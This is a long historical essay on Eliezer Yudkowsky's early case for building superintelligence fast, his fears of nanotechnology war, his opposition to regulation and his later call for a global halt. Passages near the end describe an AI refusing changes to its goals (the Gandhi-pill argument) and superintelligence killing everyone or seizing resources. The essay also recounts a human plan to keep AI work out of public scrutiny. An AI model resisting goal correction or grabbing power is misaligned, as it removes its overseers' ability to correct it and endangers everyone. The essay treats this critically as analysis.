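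In the Plan's example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. A more cautious action lowers the chance of nanowar to 20 per cent, but also lowers the chance of a Singularity to 45 per cent. Yudkowsky attached no values to these outcomes, and one can't tell from the percentages alone which action is better.

Which action is better depends on the value of the futures in which neither nanowar nor a Singularity has happened. These make up 20 per cent of futures after the bold action and 35 per cent after the cautious one. If nanowar is worth 0, a Singularity is worth 1, and a future with neither is worth *x*, then the bold action is worth 0.50 + 0.20*x* and the cautious one 0.45 + 0.35*x*. The cautious action is therefore better whenever *x* is more than a third.

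Yudkowsky had reason to think *x* was low. He believed that life as we know it would end either when people blew themselves up or when they invented better minds, so a world with neither was worth only its chance of reaching a Singularity later. The bold action scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.555, if that chance is 30 per cent, but the cautious action scores higher, by 0.59 to 0.58, if it is 40 per cent. A modest change of opinion about the distant future therefore reverses the decision. Yudkowsky said he only compared rough sizes and never did the arithmetic. He also said that navigation was the wrong skill when small changes in the model would alter the advice, and by that rule his own example doesn't settle which action is better.

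The calculation also treats every Singularity as a success, although a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky believed that any good future would have to pass through a Singularity sooner or later. So if the chance that a superintelligence would treat people well is *g*, both totals are multiplied by *g* and the comparison comes out the same. This makes sense of a remark to den Otter in March 1999 that otherwise looks reckless. Yudkowsky said that "almost regardless" of how likely an AI was to be hostile or benevolent, people would have a better chance of getting what they wanted if they created one as fast as possible.

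But *g* cancels out only if it is the same for an AI built in a hurry as for one built later, after more work on alignment. Yudkowsky did not believe such work would help much. In October 1999 he wrote that if benevolent superintelligences were possible at all, it would be because nothing interfered with their creation, not because people made a heroic effort.

Nick Bostrom, who later made his own case for early superintelligence, had objected to this, and Yudkowsky (1998) continued their exchange that December. Bostrom observed that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind can recognise what is good without being moved to do it. He wanted programmers to build strong moral drives into a superintelligence and take as many precautions as time allowed. He accepted that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but not always. Yudkowsky replied that programmers should make the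 AI seek correct moral answers instead of giving it particular answers that might be wrong. He insisted that delay always made things worse, though by varying amounts. Bostrom's objection stands even if Yudkowsky was right about the danger of fixed answers, because programmers also need time to build a mind that seeks correct answers and acts on them.

### Den Otter and Xiaoguang Li

Den Otter wanted to delay the Singularity for a selfish reason. He regarded any superintelligence other than himself as an unacceptable threat, because everyone else would be completely at its mercy. He thought a rational person would accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could be uploaded and become a superintelligence himself. In the meantime, he believed, people could escape a nanowar by moving to Mars. Since one person was unlikely to manage all this, he suggested that a group pool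 its money and brainpower and upload all its members at once.

Yudkowsky answered that if only one person could become a superintelligence, everybody would try to sabotage everybody else, and den Otter's chance of winning would be at most one in a hundred. He also said he would trust an AI more than any human, including himself, if he could read its source code. This was reasonable for the kind of program he had in mind, in which programmers would write the goals themselves. It does not apply to today's AI systems, whose behaviour comes mostly from training and cannot be determined just by reading their code.

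Yudkowsky was persuasive about den Otter's selfishness but less so about the relative dangers of nanotechnology and superintelligence. Den Otter had said that nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas a hostile superintelligence would invent new ways to defeat any defence. Yudkowsky replied that goo would certainly eat you and a superintelligence might not. He later added that there was little difference between vaporising the Earth and toasting it to charcoal. But some people might survive a nanowar, as he assumed when he planned refuges from one. People would be much less likely to survive a superintelligence that wanted them dead.

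Den Otter also asked why, if Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to blow up the world, he did nothing to stop it. Yudkowsky took this as a proposal for sabotage, even assassination, and answered that such acts would turn possible allies against him and invite attacks on AI researchers. He added that he couldn't prevent nanotechnology, only keep it from the people he could influence, who were probably the best ones to have it. This argument is close to More's later reply to Bill Joy. It does not rule out the arms control Gubrud proposed, which would bind the worst people as well as the best.

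In the same post he admitted that he might be making the mistake he saw in the nanotechnologists, since any technology that could save the world might be able to blow it up two years earlier. He hoped AI would be an exception because he guessed that a self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to abuse it. AI has since spent years between those levels, where armies and criminals can use it.

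In October 1999, Xiaoguang Li summarised Yudkowsky's case as the view that nanowar was virtually certain, that an uploaded human was no more likely to be benevolent than a designed mind, and that creating a superintelligence before the nanowar would at least remove the "house advantage" against survival. Yudkowsky accepted the summary. Li's own doubt was more basic. He thought it more than 99 per cent likely that people would matter no more to a superintelligence than virus particles matter to people. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know, but that he would put the chance of a good result between 10 and 60 per cent.

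That range is very wide for a decision of this size. If building the AI ends the danger of nanowar, the gamble makes sense only when humanity's chance of surviving without it is lower than the chance of a good result with it. At 60 per cent, a person need only think that humanity has more than a 40 per cent chance of perishing without the AI. At 10 per cent, the person must put that chance above 90 per cent, and on Li's figure above 99 per cent. In March, in a passage quoted by Brown, Yudkowsky had called the outcome "a fifty-fifty coinflip" and said that this chance was about ten times as large as that of all other happy outcomes combined. His case therefore depended on his pessimism about nanowar at least as much as on his hopes for AI.

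Lyle Burkhead, another member, told the two men that they were as out of touch with reality as Scientologists. Yudkowsky asked why, if everyone accepted a 1 per cent chance that the Earth would be destroyed, the chance could not be 10, 70 or 95 per cent. He said that no mysterious force protected people from their own mistakes. His argument fairly answers anyone who thinks high numbers are absurd in themselves, but it gives no reason to choose 70 per cent over 10.

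Brown also wanted AI developed quickly, although he thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving without an early AI. He didn't expect a superintelligence to be hostile. He saw no deadline for building one, but he thought each year of delay would mean more people dying of old age before a cure arrived.

### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology might well arrive before AI. As a fallback, the Plan proposed survival stations, probably in space, where part of humanity could live through a nanowar and eventually build an AI. A station would have to support life indefinitely and hold enough people to grow into a new society. It would also have to be ready before military nanotechnology and out of the line of fire. In dividing up resources, he put the survival of the species ahead of the survival of individuals, including himself.

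This resembles the Mars colony that he had called "Fantasyland" nine months earlier. Brown had objected that an industrial civilisation needs hundreds of thousands of specialists. Assemblers might replace most of those specialists, but Yudkowsky's stations would then depend on the invention that made them necessary. In August 1999 he estimated that military "attack goo" would arrive three months after the invention of nanotechnology, spaceships after six months and a working lunar colony after two years. He wanted engineers to do as much of the design as possible in advance, but they would have had to eliminate nearly all of the two-year delay to have a colony working before the goo arrived.

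Yudkowsky had more hope for a cruder seed AI, designed in advance to run on the immensely fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He considered this the most effective precaution, because the AI could start working soon after the first assemblers did. He also considered using tiny devices to enhance a human brain, but noted that machines able to work safely inside the body would probably arrive later than weapons. He thought a nuclear war would set civilisation back ten to fifty years without ending it, so he suggested storing knowledge about AI somewhere like Australia to give AI a better chance next time.

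### The forecasts that failed

There was no nanowar by 2015, and nobody had built the assemblers needed to fight one. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Margaret Kosal, a specialist in security and technology, examined the claim that nanotechnology would produce a new class of weapons and alter geopolitics, and concluded that it "remains to be realized". Yudkowsky had been moving his estimates in the wrong direction. In the Plan he thought the deadline was looking more like 2005 than 2020, and in early 2001 he told the list that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected.

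No seed AI arrived by the targets of 2005 and 2010 either, or by 2020, Yudkowsky's realistic date. In January 1999 he had written that "one way or the other, it should all be over by" 2025, with 2040 as the latest date, but 2025 ended with neither a Singularity nor a nanowar. He also misjudged how AI would progress, saying that a mind would take a tremendous amount of brilliant original programming, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. The systems that transformed the field instead came largely from training neural networks on ever more hardware.

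Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and that forecast was wrong. His estimate of a 70 per cent chance of disaster was not necessarily bad just because no disaster occurred. His claim about institutions, that armed states could not live with such weapons, remains untested because the weapons never appeared. But his argument for a deadline depended on the date as well as the danger. If he had built a superintelligence by 2010, he would have exposed everyone to what he put at a 40 to 90 per cent chance of a bad result, to prevent a war that nobody yet had the means to fight.

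## The Singularitarian case for keeping the decision out of politics

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would destroy humanity, but in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) he opposed having governments ban it or slow it down. He published this creed on the same day as the Plan and revised it in April 2001. Together, the two documents explain why he wanted neither governments nor voters to decide the future of AI.

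According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believed a Singularity was coming. Yudkowsky narrowed it to someone who works to bring one about. Under his Principle of Independence, a Singularitarian needs nobody's permission and would carry on alone if all the others died. He wrote that an organisation of a thousand people exists only as "a common delusion distributed across a thousand minds", which may be useful but has no real moral force. On Yudkowsky's view, even a well-informed government would have no special right to be obeyed, whereas the Extropians had mainly complained that officials don't know enough to plan progress.

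### Engineers instead of a board or a vote

In the Plan, Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" for the institute he wanted to found. The programmers tell the board of directors that a seed AI is almost ready to run. The directors are donors who thought the Singularity sounded exciting but never really came to terms with it. They lose their nerve, or they start redesigning the AI and demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a short list of rules every robot must obey. Yudkowsky considered such rules unworkable.

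When he asked who should decide how to program the AI, his first answer was "Well, me, of course." His more general answer was whoever knew the most about it. He accepted that this person might not share his philosophy, because he thought they were unlikely to do anything blatantly suicidal.

He then doubted that anyone, himself included, should have the power. In his experience, other people used power "to screw up your life", and concentrating it made it easier for somebody else to seize. He thought voting was no better, because it would give the power to whoever chose the voters. He concluded that the deep policy questions about the Singularity "are, ultimately, engineering questions", and that they should be settled by the engineers who would have answered them if they had mattered less, not by a democracy of Singularitarians or a planetary plebiscite. He admitted that engineers might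 make mistakes, but he feared that once people treated the AI's goals as a political matter, the board, the government and every television commentator would claim a say too.

His safeguard was the staff's right to leave. The code would be open to everyone, staff contracts would let people quit together without penalty, and the institute would publish its accounts and salaries. If the board interfered with the AI, the engineers could set up a new institute, though he conceded that they would have to persuade at least one major donor to back them. This arrangement includes no safeguard against the engineers themselves. It also relied on open code, but the Singularity Institute, once founded, did not plan to make its AI's code open.

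A team of engineers with contracts, donors and a shared idea of whose judgement counts is also an institution. Yudkowsky feared that directors would panic, meddle or hold on to power, but programmers about to complete the most important invention in history could do the same. Their advantage is that they understand the machine, so the case for leaving the decision to them depends largely on whether the questions are technical.

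### Whether an AI's goals are an engineering question

Some questions about AI design are technical. If Asimov's laws would not work, voting for them wouldn't help, just as a town council can't make a bridge stronger by voting. But the council properly decides whether to build the bridge and whose houses to knock down for it, and its engineers have no special knowledge of that. An AI's designers face both kinds of question. They may be able to discover whether a system will respect a patient's refusal of treatment, but they can't learn from engineering whether it should do so when the patient will otherwise die. Switching the system on also imposes a risk on everyone. Expertise might have narrowed Yudkowsky's estimate of a 10 to 60 per cent chance of a good result, but it could not have shown whether the risk was worth taking on other people's behalf.

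Yudkowsky had a better reply than deference to experts. He argued in the revised *Principles* that people in every earlier age would have got the deepest questions wrong, and that people today probably would too. He therefore still wanted the AI to seek moral answers for itself, as he had told Bostrom, and to equal or surpass humans at philosophy. The engineers would not be imposing their own values on anyone, and the AI might respect the choices of every sentient mind. A plebiscite, by contrast, could make one generation's prejudices permanent. If voters in 1700 had chosen a moral code for all time, it would very likely have permitted slavery.

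Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) developed this into a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The essay *time to think about asi constitutions* describes the core idea as an alternative to giving an AI fixed goals or values.

The reply weakens the objection considerably, but somebody still has to decide whose wishes count, how the AI should combine conflicting wishes, and what thinking more clearly means. Should the AI give weight to animals, or to people not yet born? Would a devout person with more knowledge keep her faith or lose it? The engineers would answer these questions for everyone, even if they left all later ones to the AI.

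The engineers' beliefs therefore matter. Yudkowsky's Principle of Globalism required Singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity, which excluded anyone who, like den Otter, wanted to become a superintelligence before everyone else. The rule gives the builders a personal stake in the outcome, but they could still disagree with other people about which outcomes are acceptable. In the same document, Yudkowsky wrote that even if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, creating one "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying while creating something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanowar. He called this much less attractive than a Singularity that people survived. Most voters would surely still refuse it, but they would have no say if the choice were left to engineers.

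### Nonsuppression

In September 1999 Edwin Evans asked on the Extropians' list whether Yudkowsky would object if governments banned the development of assemblers. Building one would take a lot of money and organisation, so Evans thought a ban by Japan and a few other countries might postpone the catastrophe. Den Otter's website wanted AI research monitored and "curbed if necessary". In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered both by suggesting that Singularitarians should not be the first to suppress anyone's technology. He was still unsure about this, and warned that if den Otter's side succeeded in regulating AI, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology.

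By the time Nonsuppression appeared in the *Principles*, he had four arguments for it. The most practical was his old argument that a ban would only hand nanotechnology to rogue states or terrorists. He compared a ban to refusing to build the atomic bomb in the Second World War, which could have handed victory to Hitler.

Evans's point about cost is a good answer to this. If only rich and well-organised countries can build a technology, a ban in those countries may delay it by many years. Den Otter added that the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, without which "we probably wouldn't be here right now", and that big governments were stupid but fairly good at keeping things stable. Yudkowsky partly conceded, now saying that governments should suppress the proliferation of a technology but not its creation.

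Yudkowsky said that if Zyvex built nanotechnology first, it should immediately conquer the world to prevent anyone else from getting the technology, and that the "good guys" should have done the same with nuclear weapons. Den Otter replied that the United States had not been far enough ahead of the Soviet Union, that the likely result would have been a nuclear holocaust, and that an unchecked America would probably have become a very nasty dictatorship. Gubrud, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, also thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead. The next day Yudkowsky explained that the only power he wanted from nanotechnology was the ability to stop others from using it. But that ability would amount to rule over every government on Earth, and four months later he was unwilling to trust a charity's board with authority over one computer program. The *Principles*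 kept the distinction between creation and proliferation but omitted the proposal to conquer the world.

The democratic transhumanist James Hughes agreed that bans would fail but still wanted more government. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argued that no ban on nanotechnology, genetic engineering or AI was politically feasible, because all three have peaceful uses and countries need to research defences. He thought existing institutions were inadequate and wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories, backed by sanctions and if necessary by military force. He admitted that states had refused such inspections even for nuclear and biological weapons, and that AI would be especially hard to inspect because the research needs no recognisable facility. Yudkowsky instead preferred what he called Clemmensen's Law,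 the rule that the existing system is good enough to allow a Singularity and that any radical change would probably delay it.

Yudkowsky based another argument on the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both do it than if neither did. He thought that for every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there was probably someone who felt the reverse. If each tried to sabotage the other, both would lose and the technologies would pass to people with less foresight, so a truce would suit them both. However, the puzzle has only two players, and here billions of other people would bear the consequences, just as people downstream would if two factories agreed never to report each other's pollution.

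He also feared that regulation would spread, and compared it to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He predicted that anyone who lobbied for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered AI as well. In the next few years governments did almost the opposite. *Its Time for the Environmentalists to Think Small* reports that President Clinton made a national nanotechnology initiative a top priority, and that the Bush administration then asked for $518.9 million for the research, 23 per cent more than in the 2001 fiscal year. Hughes wrote in 2007 that Joy's call for relinquishment had had little effect on policy. No country adopted the first law, so these events don't show whether the second would have followed, but they suggest politicians were less prone to panic than Yudkowsky supposed.

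A bill restricting both nanotechnology and AI might even have served Yudkowsky's purpose. He expected AI about ten years after nanotechnology, so a law that delayed nanotechnology by fifteen years and AI by four would have let AI arrive first. When den Otter remarked that people could evade any law, Yudkowsky asked whether he really expected nanotechnology laws to be easier to evade than AI laws. The question implies that Yudkowsky thought AI laws would be at least as easy to evade, in which case a law against both might well have slowed nanotechnology, which he feared, more than AI, which he wanted. He opposed such a bill partly because he believed that a ban would change who built nanotechnology but not do much to change when it was built. He also suspected that AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology research could supply.

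The last argument was ethical. Yudkowsky wrote that people can't trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, because the good end that was supposed to justify the means so often never arrives. He said he could not presume to know better than the people developing the dangerous technologies, and that suppressing their work would be like steering a car "by shooting out the tires". This is a sensible warning against overconfidence, but it applies at least as strongly to his own project. Legislators can repeal a ban that turns out to be a mistake, whereas nobody may be able to undo the launch of a superintelligence. He would have answered that a ban coerces people and a research project does not. That is true of most research, but not obviously of a project whose own founder thinks it may kill everyone.

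### Solidarity and the cost of delay

The Principle of Solidarity opposed any delay. Yudkowsky repeated that people could choose only whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first, and said that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. If they left the problem to a later generation, he argued, that generation would face the same choice, and many people would die of old age in the meantime. Elsewhere in the *Principles* he noted that 150,000 people die every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted to keep them alive. He also argued that only coercion could delay the technologies for long, and that coercion would make the outcome worse by driving the work into secret projects, probably run by rogue states or terrorists.

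The deaths added up to about 55 million a year, a little under 1 per cent of the six billion people then alive. If a friendly superintelligence would have prevented all of them, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of the AI killing everyone by one percentage point, even without counting future generations. The argument therefore works only if an extra year of preparation would reduce that chance by less than this.

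Yudkowsky was right that delay would leave people with the same options, but it could still improve their odds. His own revisions are evidence of this. He had once been sure that a superintelligence would be ethical, but by April 2001 he was writing that the invention of "Friendly AI", his name for work on alignment, had made things "a bit more complicated". If a few years of thought could lead the most committed advocate of speed to revise his views, a few more years might have been useful too.

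His point about secrecy is stronger, though it depends on how easy the work is to hide. A few people with ordinary computers could escape notice. But Yudkowsky expected to need rented supercomputers to run his own seed AI, and there are few of those.

### Avoiding public attention

In the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the easiest and safest path to the Singularity would be one where politicians did not interfere, television ignored the subject and the people most hostile to technology were worrying about something else. He doubted that such a path existed, since somebody was bound to spread the idea. But if the project could reach the Singularity without becoming a public policy issue, he wrote, "I think maybe we should." He intended to recruit programmers and rich technology enthusiasts first and to approach the general public only when necessary. He was also prepared to oppose attempts to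 regulate AI and, if they succeeded, to evade the regulations. The Singularitarians' mailing list, which opened in March 1999, already followed a similar policy. Its announcement, *LIST*, restricted membership and ruled out general debate about the Singularity.

Yudkowsky did not propose to lie. He thought an introductory article could leave out the more startling ideas, but a reader who later learned the whole story should not feel deceived. He also considered it unethical to win people over with the hope of a wonderful future and then use that hope to persuade them that there were no risks.

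People can't object to a risk that nobody has told them about, however honest the introductory articles are. Yudkowsky saw this problem, but he called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" somewhat moot, because everyone would find out eventually. That prediction doesn't justify the silence. His position is also hard to reconcile with his September 1999 post, in which he objected to curbs on AI because they would force the project to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction". If public supervision catches errors, a project needs it just as much when its engineers choose secrecy.

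In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, accused the Singularity Institute of a "fundamental error" in failing to see how important the political process was to making AI safe. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) quoted *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's guide to designing a benevolent AI, which predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

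Yudkowsky responded by asking Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make a safe Singularity more likely if the government tried to enforce it. He said no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard answered that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation, and that he did not claim to know exactly how to regulate. The challenge was fair, and in 2003 it was very hard to meet, because nobody could tell an inspector what a dangerous AI would look like. But nobody, including the engineers, could have given Hibbard a design for a reliably friendly superintelligence in enough detail to build.

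## Why Yudkowsky abandoned the case for speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky stopped arguing for speed in late 2002, and since 2023 he has called for governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere. His views about AI changed, though he never came to trust governments. He first gave up the belief that a superintelligence would turn out good without anyone making it so.

### The belief that intelligence brings goodness

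In 2008 Yudkowsky published a series of essays about his own mistakes, in which he calls his younger selves "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls concluding that superintelligence must bring "supermorality", because he had built his own moral code by thinking hard and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He wasn't certain then that killing people was wrong, but as he wrote in *Could Anything Be Right?*, he thought a superintelligence was bound to find the right answer.

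In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs an argument he had by 1997 that people should build a superintelligence whatever the truth about morality. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility does not affect the choice. If life does have a meaning, philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, and people need a superintelligence to find it for them. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that life has a meaning, and that building a superintelligence would then be worth 1. Building one has an expected value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.3, and not building one has an expected value of zero.

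The second zero is wrong because people want to stay alive whether or not life has a cosmic meaning. If a superintelligence finds no meaning and kills them, they lose something they value. If that loss also counts as 1, building the superintelligence is worth 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4.

Yudkowsky noticed the problem in 2000, the year he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he realized that Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. He considered this a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory and set out to fix it by giving the AI a fallback morality.

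Yudkowsky's essays are recollections, and he warns that he can't be sure of the order of events. His posts from the time were also less certain of supermorality than the essays suggest. In October 1999 he put the chance of a good result at 10 to 60 per cent. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he explains this by comparing his younger self to a teenager who knows that cars crash but doesn't wear a seat belt. He could admit that the Singularity might go wrong without feeling that this could really happen.

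### Friendly AI, still at full speed

The institute's founders meant to build the AI themselves. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name, dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and gives the institute's first official mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky announced in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

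In *Creating Friendly AI*, released in June 2001, Yudkowsky no longer relied on a superintelligence being good automatically. He argued that programmers had to design its goals carefully, but he still wanted it built soon, for a new reason. More powerful computers reduce the skill needed to build an AI, because brute force can make up for a lack of understanding, but they don't reduce the skill needed to make it friendly. Each year of delay therefore increases the number of people who can build an AI but can't make it safe. He concluded that the best time to build a friendly AI was shortly after computers became fast enough.

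The argument depended on the leading projects having the cleverest researchers and on friendliness adding little extra work. Yudkowsky guessed that it would take at most a tenth of the programming effort, so a careful team would not fall far behind a careless one. He admitted that this would not hold if computing power became so abundant that people could breed AIs by trial and selection instead of designing them. Friendliness would then be harder and require more resources, and a project that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects but not a hundred. Today's systems, which companies train with enormous computing power and do not fully understand, are closer to this case than to the hand-written program he planned.

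He also still believed a version of the steward argument. He thought people abuse power because evolution favoured those who did, and an AI would have no such history. He therefore saw no good reason a friendly AI shouldn't "race at maximum speed to superintelligence" and acquire as much material power as it could.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky writes that he should have stopped in 2001 and reconsidered everything. He had based his whole strategy on the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous, and he kept the strategy when he dropped the assumption. In *Raised in Technophilia*, he describes doing the same with nanotechnology. When he first saw it as a threat to human survival, he decided to build AI before it arrived, as he had already been planning to do, "but now, with a different reason". This weakens the deadline argument as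 he made it, because even if the danger was real, he had not chosen his plan by asking what would best prevent it.

### Why a clever machine need not be kind

In 2002, Yudkowsky was writing a science fiction story about a device that forces events towards a particular outcome without thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes comparing it with human intelligence and with natural selection, which produces eyes and wings without any aim. He saw all three as "optimization processes", meaning processes that steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, which need not be ones people would like.

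One part of a chess program works out which positions could follow from each move, and another part scores those positions. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will try to lose with all the skill it previously used to win. In the same way, a superintelligence could be excellent at predicting the results of its actions whether it scored those results by human happiness or by the number of paperclips. Nick Bostrom later named this idea the orthogonality thesis, having made much the same point in his 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky.

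Yudkowsky argues on his website that a superintelligence with a foolish goal would not choose to change it. He gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would foresee the killings and does not now want them. An AI that wanted paperclips would refuse a change that made it want something else, for the same reason.

The thesis is only that a brilliant mind could have almost any goal, and it leaves open which goals are likely. Some philosophers argue that a machine will have to learn its goals, because nobody can write a complicated goal into it in advance, and that the reasoning involved could lead it to ethics. It might, but an AI could also learn about human morality without adopting it, just as an anthropologist can learn everything about a taboo without starting to follow it.

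Yudkowsky now saw that his 1997 design would have killed everyone and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". Presumably it would have made these because it had not yet found a purpose, and such tools are useful for almost any purpose.

### The end of the hurry

Yudkowsky dates his decision to stop to late 2002. He had always granted that he might be making a fundamental mistake, but had argued that the danger of waiting justified going ahead on his best guess. He now rejected this argument, reasoning that a person who steps on a landmine dies however good their reasons for walking there. He also concluded that being more careful than one's rivals doesn't help if the task demands more care than anyone has taken. He had previously assumed that haste would not make an AI less likely to be benevolent, but he now thought that an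 AI built in a hurry had almost no chance of being benevolent.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. Anyone who insisted on solving it first would therefore probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know you will like it there. This is right about a team whose AI would kill everyone, but it doesn't stop a rival that thinks its own AI is safe. Legg's objection also applied to Yudkowsky's new plan, and it is one reason Yudkowsky eventually wanted everyone to stop.

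On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". The institute's record broadly fits this account, since it began developing a programming language for AI in 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. But Yudkowsky still aimed to build AI long after he abandoned the case for speed. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute shifted its focus from accelerating AI to the risks of AI in 2005. Yet the institute's 2007 mission statement still began with developing a safe, self-modifying AI, and as late as 2013 the institute said in its mission statement that it would create a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

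The last belief Yudkowsky gave up was that somebody could solve alignment in time. Yudkowsky (2006) had written that the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it". By 2022 he thought success so unlikely that he suggested, half in jest, that humanity aim to "die with dignity". In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed soon enough.

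### The same institutions, now building AI

None of this made him think better of regulators. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cited an estimate that slow drug approval by the FDA prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000 to 120,000. He still believed, as he had when he was younger, that governments would do nothing sensible about friendly AI. But he wrote that his earlier hopes for science and private industry "now seem equally wrongheaded".

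Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains why institutions fail. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) describes it as a book about how a world run by markets can contain so much that is bad. Markets are good at finding chances to make money, but much worse at finding chances to do good that nobody can profit from. Yudkowsky gave several causes. Sometimes the people who make a decision don't benefit from getting it right, and sometimes they can't tell good advice from bad. He most emphasized situations in which everyone would be better off if they all changed at once, but anyone who changes alone is worse off.

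His main example was babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. In the United States, the fat in this food came from soybean oil, and many babies developed liver damage. In one comparison of babies who already had such damage, 18 of 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. Yet when Yudkowsky wrote, doctors needed a special permit to use the fish-oil product, Omegaven, and could get one only after a baby's liver had begun to fail. Nobody wanted the babies to die, but most voters had never heard of the problem, researchers gained little prestige by repeating other people's studies, and doctors who knew the answer could not change the rules.

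Critics have disputed who was to blame. The journalist Kevin Drum points out on his blog, Jabberwocking, that the FDA gave a Boston pharmacist, Kathleen Gura, emergency approval to try Omegaven on a patient in 2002. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story* defends the charge of delay by citing complaints from 2013 and 2014 that the agency had still not approved the drug. The FDA approved it in 2018. Both accounts may be correct, because an agency can grant exceptions quickly and still be slow to approve a drug for general use.

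The book's Bank of Japan example has held up less well. Yudkowsky, who was no expert, claimed to have recognised that the bank's monetary policy was costing Japan trillions of dollars. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that he misread the evidence and that the mistake undermines a key point of the book. If so, the example shows the risk of assuming that you know better than an institution because you think it is failing.

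The diagnosis also applies to AI. Suppose the heads of five companies each think their race has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and all would rather slow down. One that slows down alone loses its investors and best staff to the other four, and the danger hardly falls, so all five keep going. Yudkowsky had noticed some of these pressures by 2008, when he wrote that AI researchers who admitted they weren't ready lost status immediately, and that a rival's success felt far more real to researchers than their own fatal mistake. In *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, a chapter of the book, he argued that investors have to back what they expect other investors to back, much as voters avoid candidates they expect others to reject. He had once wanted to leave the builders of AI alone because he distrusted institutions, but he now saw that the builders were also institutions and had the same faults.

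### The halt, and the competence it needs

In a March 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to track every advanced chip sold and to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the institute's president, repeated the demand in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They proposed making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research into more efficient methods.

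The obvious objection is that governments too incompetent to approve a baby's food cannot run such a treaty. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection in *Creating Friendly AI*. When Bill Joy wrote that "we" should relinquish dangerous technologies, Yudkowsky replied that this assumed a unity that humanity "simply does not possess". He challenged anyone who proposed a halt to start with something easier, such as getting every country to give up nuclear weapons, which no one has done.

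Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nuclear weapons offer a hopeful precedent. Many people who had lived through two world wars expected a third, but leaders on both sides avoided one because they understood that they would suffer too. A superintelligence would kill the leaders of whichever country built it, so they argue that no government would gain by cheating. The materials for building AI are also easier to monitor than they were in 2001, when Yudkowsky imagined a lone hacker building an AI in a basement. The most capable systems now need large data centres full of chips that very few companies can make.

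The two positions together suggest a further reply, which is that a government might be hopeless at licensing superintelligence but still able to forbid it. In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that any law could guarantee a friendly AI, because an inspector can't check whether programmers have deceived themselves. Enforcing a halt requires much less understanding, since inspectors need only count chips and measure electricity.

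It would still need the will to do so, and the answer on this point is weaker. A president who is certain that superintelligence means death has no reason to cheat, but one who puts the risk at 5 per cent and expects a rival to cheat may have a strong reason. Superintelligence also has no precedent like Hiroshima, which showed Cold War leaders what nuclear weapons could do. One reader of Astral Codex Ten predicted that both the United States and China would build hidden data centres, while another thought they would struggle to hide them from each other's spies. The first also noted that some improvements need little computing power, so counting chips would not detect them.

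### Whether he overcorrected

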